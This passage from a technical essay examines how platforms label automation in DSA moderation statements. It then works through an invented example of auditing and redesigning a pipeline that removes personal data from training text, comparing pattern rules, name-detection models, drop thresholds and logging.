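TikTok declared 92% of all its statements, not just those about removals, fully automated in both detection and decision. Meta's Facebook and Instagram marked nearly all of theirs as automatically detected and partially automated in the decision.

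The reports and the database cover different periods. Meta's figures, for example, run from late April to the end of September 2023 and overlap with the database by only a few days. A change in moderation practice could explain a small gap, but hardly a fall from over 90% to zero.

Trujillo and colleagues think part of the problem may be interpretation. Meta wrote that its software removes or demotes a post when its confidence is high enough and selects other posts for human review, which is the design of the toxicity cascade. Meta also uses human reviewers to check the automation's accuracy, and may have called the decisions partially automated for that reason. Trujillo and colleagues disagree with that label because no person takes part in the removal itself.

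They have the better argument. If checking a model's accuracy afterwards made each of its decisions only partially automated, almost no well-run system could make a fully automated decision. Meta's reading does show how broad the middle category, "partially automated", can be. It might include decisions made by a moderator who studies a post with a score beside it, by a moderator who approves a hundred suggestions a minute, or by a model that works alone and is occasionally audited.

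Interpretation can't explain every discrepancy. X wrote in its report that it sometimes acts automatically on a model's output, yet it marked no statement as even partially automated. On 5 October 2023, YouTube disabled about 730,000 items, mostly advertisements, compared with a median of about 113,000 a day. Almost all the entries for that spike are marked as involving no automation. Pinterest's entries, by contrast, largely agreed with its report, which already used three levels of automation.

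These figures are from the first months of a new system, and platforms may have changed how they fill in the fields. Comparing platforms' pipelines requires checking what each platform means by "partially", because a difference in the numbers may only reflect a difference in definition.

### Whether someone could repeat the decision

Even an accurate entry may not let a reader check the decision. Brandes (2026) argues in *Record Sufficiency* that a good record should let a reader explain the decision, see its limits, challenge it, and re-derive it. To re-derive it, a reader needs to know what was at issue, the material, the rule and how someone applied it, the result, and whether the decision can be repeated at all. A record can meet the last requirement by stating that the decision can't be repeated and why, for instance because a person exercised judgment.

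Brandes turned the four uses into ten questions and compared them with the 35 fields of the DSA database, whose current version dates from July 2025 and still includes both automation fields. The fields fully cover four of the questions and partly cover two. No field covers the other four, including whether anyone could re-derive the decision.

Platforms could still have answered in the free text, so Brandes examined 25 real statements from 25 platforms, 23 of them from a single day in November 2026. None said whether or how someone could repeat the decision. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. One of the better statements named two permissions that a browser extension had requested but didn't use. Another platform filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty".

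The sample is small, a language model did the coding, and only the author checked it. Brandes also wrote the questions with his own earlier record format in mind. But it is easy to confirm from the list of fields that none is for re-derivation. The statements that users receive may contain more than the public versions, which must leave out personal data. For example, the DSA requires the users' versions to include information about appeals, which the database has no field for.

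Brandes also shows that examining a record by itself cannot reveal whether it is true, because a false record can have the same form as a true one. Trujillo and colleagues could expose the conflicting figures only because the platforms had published a second account of the same work.

A record that lets someone re-derive a decision would not make an opaque stage readable. Suppose a platform stated that version 12 of its toxicity model had scored a comment 0.97 and that the limit was 0.95. Anyone with the comment and the saved model could run the model again to check the score, but could not have predicted 0.97 by reading the comment and the model. If the blocklist had removed the comment, the platform would only need to state the matched word and the version of the list, and a reader could repeat the decision by looking for the word in both the comment and the list.

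## A worked example: classifying and redesigning a pipeline that removes personal data

A pipeline that removes personal data from training text decides whether to keep each document and which strings in it to mask. It usually combines patterns with a trained model, so it is a good test of the whole procedure.

### How tools find personal data

Presidio, Microsoft's widely used open-source tool for detecting personally identifiable information (PII), has a separate recogniser for each type of data. According to Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio*, the recogniser for email addresses matches a pattern and then checks that the address has a valid form. The one for payment cards looks for 12 to 19 digits and tests a checksum.

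The card-number check doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. A number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. For 4111 1111 1111 1111 the total is 30, so it passes. Changing the last digit to 2 makes the total 31, so that number fails. A reviewer can do this on paper, so the stage is readable, though about one random number in ten also passes. An IP address, which identifies a device on the internet, has no check digit. For the common format of four numbers, a rule can do little more than confirm that none of them exceeds 255.

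Names have no fixed format. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains that Presidio uses a trained model from spaCy, a library of language-processing models, to find names that nobody has listed in advance. Microsoft's page describes this method as "custom logic and context", which a reviewer could easily mistake for more hand-written code.

Presidio also gives each match a score, which nearby words can raise. In Microsoft's *Example 6*, a pattern for US zip codes matches any five digits, so its matches start at 0.01. If the word "zip" appears nearby, Presidio adds 0.35 and then raises the total to at least 0.4. A team that ignores matches below 0.4 would mask the number in "My zip code is 90210" but not 90210 on its own.

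Besides a pattern and a word list, this rule depends on spaCy, which supplies the lemmas, or dictionary forms, that Presidio uses to compare words. The GitHub bug report *Context words are used outside the suffix/prefix window* describes words that raised a score from too far away, and the discussion mentions a model's part-of-speech tagging as a possible cause. To count a context rule as readable, a reviewer should make sure it compares exact strings.

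Finally, the tool needs a rule for overlapping matches. Yashwant and colleagues sort all matches by where they start, put the longer one first if two start together, and skip any match that overlaps one they have already accepted. Under this rule, a model's mistake can cause the tool to discard a correct pattern match. Suppose the text is "Greta Fontaine 412-555-7310" and the model wrongly includes "412" in the name. The name starts first, so the tool skips the phone number, and the output is `NAME-555-7310`. Yashwant and colleagues had a similar problem when spaCy extended a name across a line break into the address below. They now cut off every name at the end of the line.

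### How accurate the patterns are

Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues (2023) ran Presidio and their own regular expressions on the whole of C4 for *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora*. They then checked a random sample of 200 detections of each type from each method. These are the shares that were correct:

| Type of data | Presidio | Regular expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 99.0% | 74.5% |
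| Phone number | 95.5% | 67.5% |
| International bank account number | 98.5% | 7.5% |
| IP address | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Credit card number | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| US Social Security number | 0% | 0% |
| Name | 52.0% | No usable expression |

Presidio also uses patterns for every type except names, so the table should not be read as a comparison between a model and rules. The widest gap, for bank accounts, arises because Presidio tests a checksum and the regular expressions did not. Multiplying the detections by the shares suggests that both methods found a similar number of real accounts, about 4,700 and 4,000. The checksum mainly removed article numbers and other strings that look like accounts. Presidio did poorly on IP addresses because it often labelled a single colon as an address.

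This audit could not show how much personal data both methods missed, because that would have required reading whole documents and marking every instance.

Better rules can still help. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) introduces new regular expressions and adds checks that a reviewer can follow, such as rejecting a phone number if its area code is impossible or it appears near the word "ISBN". On the Pile, the share of phone detections that were correct rose from almost none to about 30%. One remaining error was the line `MAXINT=2147483647`, a programming constant whose first three digits are the area code for Dallas.

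Teams that build training sets remove personal data in different ways. *StarCoder* (2023), which introduced a language model for code, reports that a trained detector beat regular expressions on all three types of data it compared. *StarCoder* left usernames unmasked because the detector confused them with parts of file paths. *Dolma* (2024) used only regular expressions to find email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. *GlotCC* (2024), a corpus for minority languages, left phone numbers in the text because the patterns for matching them produced too many false matches.

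### How accurate the models are

Yashwant and colleagues tested four designs on 100 synthetic résumés, each with nine pieces of personal data. The three designs with a model caught everything. The patterns caught eight of the nine pieces in each résumé, or 88.9%, and always missed the name of the person giving a reference. The generator drew all 100 reference names from a list of five and put them in the same layout each time, which makes the perfect score for unknown names hard to trust.

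*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) reports a broader test of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 32 benchmarks. On one large synthetic set, the model reached an F1 of 0.855, compared with 0.431 for Presidio. On English customer-support messages, it scored 0.975 for email addresses but only 0.394 for names, the type for which a pipeline most needs a model.

*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) reports the strongest recent result for data with a fixed format. Its model has 141 million parameters and covers 12 types of personal data, including card, passport and phone numbers, but not names. Hsu and Berlin adjusted the model and three larger detectors, including Privacy Filter, so that each would raise few false alarms on 100,000 real chatbot conversations. Their model then found the largest share of the personal data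 in 11 of 14 comparisons using their own labels, and in 9 of 14 using the benchmarks' original labels.

These numbers depend heavily on how a benchmark defines personal data. Hsu and Berlin found that one benchmark labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. In *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026), all eight systems scored below 0.14, and Presidio came first. About a quarter of the items in that test were tags from financial reports, which Presidio was not built to find. A team choosing a name model would learn more from testing models on a few hundred of its own documents than from these rankings.

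It should also test the whole pipeline. When Minko and colleagues measured name detection on Russian text, GLiNER2 scored an F1 of 85.2% alone but 60.6% after the pipeline had mapped its labels and merged its matches. A smaller model of their own did best in the full pipeline, with 75.7%.

### An invented pipeline, stage by stage

All the counts in the following example are invented. A team has 10,000 forum posts that a learned language filter has already admitted, and processes them like this:

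```
matches = emails, IP addresses, phone numbers, valid card numbers
names   = name_model(document), spans that score 0.80 or more

matches + names is 6 or more     -> drop the document
otherwise                        -> mask all matches and names
```

The limit of six comes from *Dolma*, which masked up to five matches in a document and removed any document with more. *Dolma* explains that a page full of phone numbers and email addresses probably contains other kinds of personal data. The 2023 audit of C4 gives this some support. Of the 100 documents with the most detections, 57% were things like phone directories, voter lists and family trees. The other 43% were harmless lists of numbers, such as ISBNs.

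The team's pipeline differs from *Dolma*'s in that it counts names too. It adds up the matches before it resolves any overlaps. The reviewer begins by classifying the stages:

| Stage | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns for emails, IP addresses and phone numbers | Readable | A reviewer can work out every match |
| Pattern and checksum for card numbers | Readable | The sum needs only pencil and paper |
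| Name model | Opaque | Only a run shows which words it marks |
| Overlap rule | Readable, with an opaque result | It may have to choose between a match and a name |
| Limit of six | Readable, with an opaque result | Part of the total comes from the model |
| Masking | Readable for matches, opaque for names | It replaces whatever the earlier stages marked |

The limit of six is also the pipeline's only router, and it depends partly on the model's output.

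### What the rules settle

The pipeline drops 120 documents and keeps 9,880. In 70 of the dropped documents, the patterns alone find six or more matches. The other 50 reach six only because of the names.

To apply the settled-by-rules test, the reviewer asks what could happen if the model returned something else. If a document has *p* pattern matches and the model finds *n* names, the pipeline drops it when

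*p* + *n* ≥ 6

Since *n* can't be negative, a document with six or more pattern matches is dropped whatever the model returns. Any other document is kept if the model finds no names and dropped if it finds enough. Even a gardening post with no personal data could be dropped if the model marked six of its words as names. The rules alone therefore determine 70 of the 10,000 drop-or-keep outcomes, or 0.7%.

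The model is unlikely to detect six people in a post about tomatoes, but names can still dominate such a count. Presidio detected 1.44 billion names in C4's 365 million documents, about four per document, and only about half of the detections that the researchers checked were correct. On ordinary web pages, counting names towards a limit of six would drop far more than the 50 documents in this example.

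The order of operations also matters here. If the pipeline resolved overlaps before counting, one long name match could replace two phone number matches and reduce a document's count from six to five. The rules would then no longer settle all of the 70.

### Letting only the patterns decide what to drop

The team can fix most of this by changing one line:

```
matches is 6 or more     -> drop the document
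otherwise                -> mask all matches and names
```

The model still runs, but the names it finds no longer count towards the limit. The pipeline now drops 70 documents and keeps the other 50, masking the matches and any names the model finds in them.

| | Original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| Documents dropped | 120 | 70 |
| Documents kept | 9,880 | 9,930 |
| Drops settled by rules | 70 of 120 | 70 of 70 |
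| Retentions settled by rules | 0 of 9,880 | 9,930 of 9,930 |
| All drop-or-keep outcomes settled by rules | 0.7% | 100% |
| Finished texts settled by rules | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The last row is unchanged. The rules still settle the finished text for only the 70 documents of which nothing remains, because the model could mask a word in any of the others. A team that reports "100% settled by rules" therefore has to say which decision it means.

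A second change lets the model add to what the patterns mask but not take anything away. When two matches overlap, the pipeline can mask every character that either one covers, instead of choosing between them. It then masks the whole phone number in "Greta Fontaine 412-555-7310", even if the model gets the end of the name wrong.

The edit-and-compare test shows what the team gained from the redesign. Suppose someone proposes raising the limit from six to eight, and 45 of the 70 documents have at least eight pattern matches. In the original pipeline, the reviewer can be sure only that those 45 will still be dropped. The answer for the other 9,955 is "can't tell", because it depends on how many names the model finds. In the redesigned pipeline, the reviewer can list the 25 documents that will no longer be dropped and be sure that no other document will be affected.

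The redesigned pipeline will still drop some documents wrongly, such as a catalogue with six part numbers that look like phone numbers. But the shop's owner can now learn exactly which six strings caused the drop, and the team can add a rule for part numbers without wondering what the name model will do.

### The names that stay in the text

The redesign is worse for people named in the 50 documents that the pipeline now keeps. The pipeline used to delete the text of these documents, including every name, but now it removes a name only if the model finds it.

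How many remain depends on the model and the writing. In *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) tested their model on short synthetic examples. It found 99.4% of names when the words just before them hinted at what followed, and 88.5% when there was no hint. If the 50 documents contained 400 names, it would miss two or three at the first rate and 46 at the second. Uppala's results for customer-support messages suggest that the miss rate could be higher on real forum posts.

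The model would miss some kinds of names more often than others. According to its model card, Privacy Filter may overlook uncommon names, regional naming customs and initials. But this also weakens the case for the original design. A document listing twenty people would have gone over the limit and been removed only if the model recognised their names, so the old rule gave the most protection to people whose names the model already handled well.

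A leftover name does less harm once the email address and phone number beside it are gone, but Yashwant and colleagues point out that a name with a job title and an employer often identifies a person. A trained model may also repeat what it has read. When Subramani, Ghate and Diab prompted a 6.9-billion-parameter model with the text that came before 483 pieces of personal data in its training set, it reproduced 13.6% of them exactly. The 483 pieces were email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers, so the rate for names could be higher or lower.

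If the team can't accept missing these 50 documents, it can lower the limit instead of bringing the names back. Dropping every document with four or more pattern matches might catch many of them, and a reviewer could still predict every case. It would also remove some harmless documents, which the team can count before it decides.

### Removing the model altogether

Without the name model, the whole pipeline after the language filter is readable, and the rules determine both which texts are dropped and what the finished texts contain, but all the names stay in.

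Some teams have accepted this. *The German Commons* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed German text, uses Presidio and regular expressions for emails, phone numbers, IP addresses and account numbers, but does not list names among the data it removes. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), a dataset of posts and comments, makes the same choice. Its filter masked 13,373 strings in about 2.7 million text fields, and over half of those strings were cryptocurrency wallet addresses. These counts do not show how many names remain.

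Speed is another reason to drop the model. Subramani, Ghate and Diab call tools like Presidio infeasibly slow for pretraining corpora. In Yashwant and colleagues' test on résumés averaging 523 characters, the patterns took 0.20 milliseconds per résumé, Presidio took 37.59, and a design that ran only spaCy's name component took 13.48. At those rates, one processor core would need about two days to process a billion résumés with the patterns, 435 days with Presidio and 156 with the name component. Web pages are usually longer, but a team with a thousand cores could still run the name component over a billion of them in a day or so, which suggests that the obstacle is budget more than feasibility.

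The team would lose more than names, because people don't always write numbers in digits. When de Bourcy and colleagues spelled digits out as words, as in "two six eight", their model still found 67.4% of the personal data, while an ordinary phone pattern would find none of these numbers. But the model found only 31.8% of phone numbers that appeared without any clue to what they were, and a pattern can find those if the format fits. This is a good reason to keep the patterns even when a strong model is available.

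### Replacing the model with rules distilled from it

A compromise is to run the model once on a large sample, collect the strings it marks as names, and use the saved list from then on. The saved list is a machine-written blocklist, readable for the same reasons as the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

According to Yashwant and colleagues, early tools for medical records combined patterns with lists of known names, but struggled because names vary too much to list. In their 2023 audit of C4, Subramani and colleagues also found names difficult, and gave up on writing a regular expression for them because it would have produced too many false matches.

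A distilled list would miss every name that wasn't in the sample, and it would mask the "mark" in "mark the date" unless the rule checked for capital letters. It would also preserve the model's mistakes. In Yashwant and colleagues' test, spaCy tagged the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person, and a list built from its output would keep masking the word until somebody noticed. Before switching, the team should compare the list with the model on documents that weren't used to build either one, and have people read the cases where the results differ.

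The list works best where the names are known in advance. A company that handles support tickets knows which customer wrote each one and can search the ticket for exact matches of that name. Yashwant and colleagues do this in all four of their designs. A web crawl has no such register, but the team could still use a list for common names and leave the rest to the model. Listed names would then always be masked, as long as the team applies the list to the original text.

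### Logging what each stage did

The last remedy is to record what each stage returned for every document, along with the model's version and the cut-off in force. These records let the team explain later why the pipeline removed a name from a post, but they don't change any outcomes, and the name model stays as opaque as before.

On request, Presidio already returns each match with its original score, the amount that context added and the word that triggered the increase. The team would have to add the model version and the result of the overlap rule.

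The main danger is that a log of personal data is itself personal data. The log should store the position and type of each match rather than the matched text, and the team needs to control who can see both the log and the original text. At 100 bytes per document, a log for a billion documents would take up 100 gigabytes, far less than the text itself.

Brandes also wants each decision recorded when it is made, because a reader can't distinguish an accurate record written later from a rationalisation. A pipeline can easily do this by writing its log as it runs. Running the current model on an old document would show only what the model does today.

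| Remedy | Drop-or-keep outcomes settled by rules | What happens to names | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only pattern matches | 100% | The model masks those it finds | Missed names in 50 more documents |
| Remove the model | 100% | All stay | No protection for names |
| Use a distilled list | 100% | The list masks those it contains | Missed names, and ordinary words masked by mistake |
| Keep the original and log it | 0.7% | The model masks those it finds, or they vanish with the document | Storage, and a new set of sensitive data |

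For this pipeline, the best choice is the first remedy combined with logging. Dropping a document is harsher than masking names in it, and the team can use patterns to decide which documents to drop with only a modest loss of privacy. Masking names requires a model, and the most a reviewer can reasonably demand for that step is a log. In medical notes, one missed name can do serious harm, so a team might prefer to drop too many documents, even if nobody could predict which ones.

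### A record for the reviewer

The reviewer can put the results on one page. The proposed form below uses invented figures for the redesigned pipeline. It has a separate verdict for each decision because a single verdict for the whole pipeline would hide the difference between dropping and masking.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data | 10,000 forum posts, after the language filter; date of the sample |
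| Versions | Code, patterns, name model and spaCy |
| Readable stages | Patterns, card checksum, count of matches, overlap rule |
| Opaque stages | Name model; before the sample, the language filter |
| Routers | Limit of six, which uses a readable count |
| Drop-or-keep outcomes settled by rules | 10,000 of 10,000 (70 drops, 9,930 retentions) |
| Finished texts settled by rules | 70 of 10,000 |
| Strings masked | 2,000, of which patterns found 800 and the model alone 1,200 |
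| Edit test | Limit raised from six to eight: 25 changes predicted, the same 25 observed |
| Known cost | Names that the model misses in the 9,930 retained posts; share missed in a hand-checked sample |
| Verdict on dropping | Readable |
| Verdict on masking emails, addresses and numbers | Readable |
| Verdict on masking names | Opaque; the log gives the score and model version for each name masked |
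| Verdict on admission by language | Opaque; outside this review |
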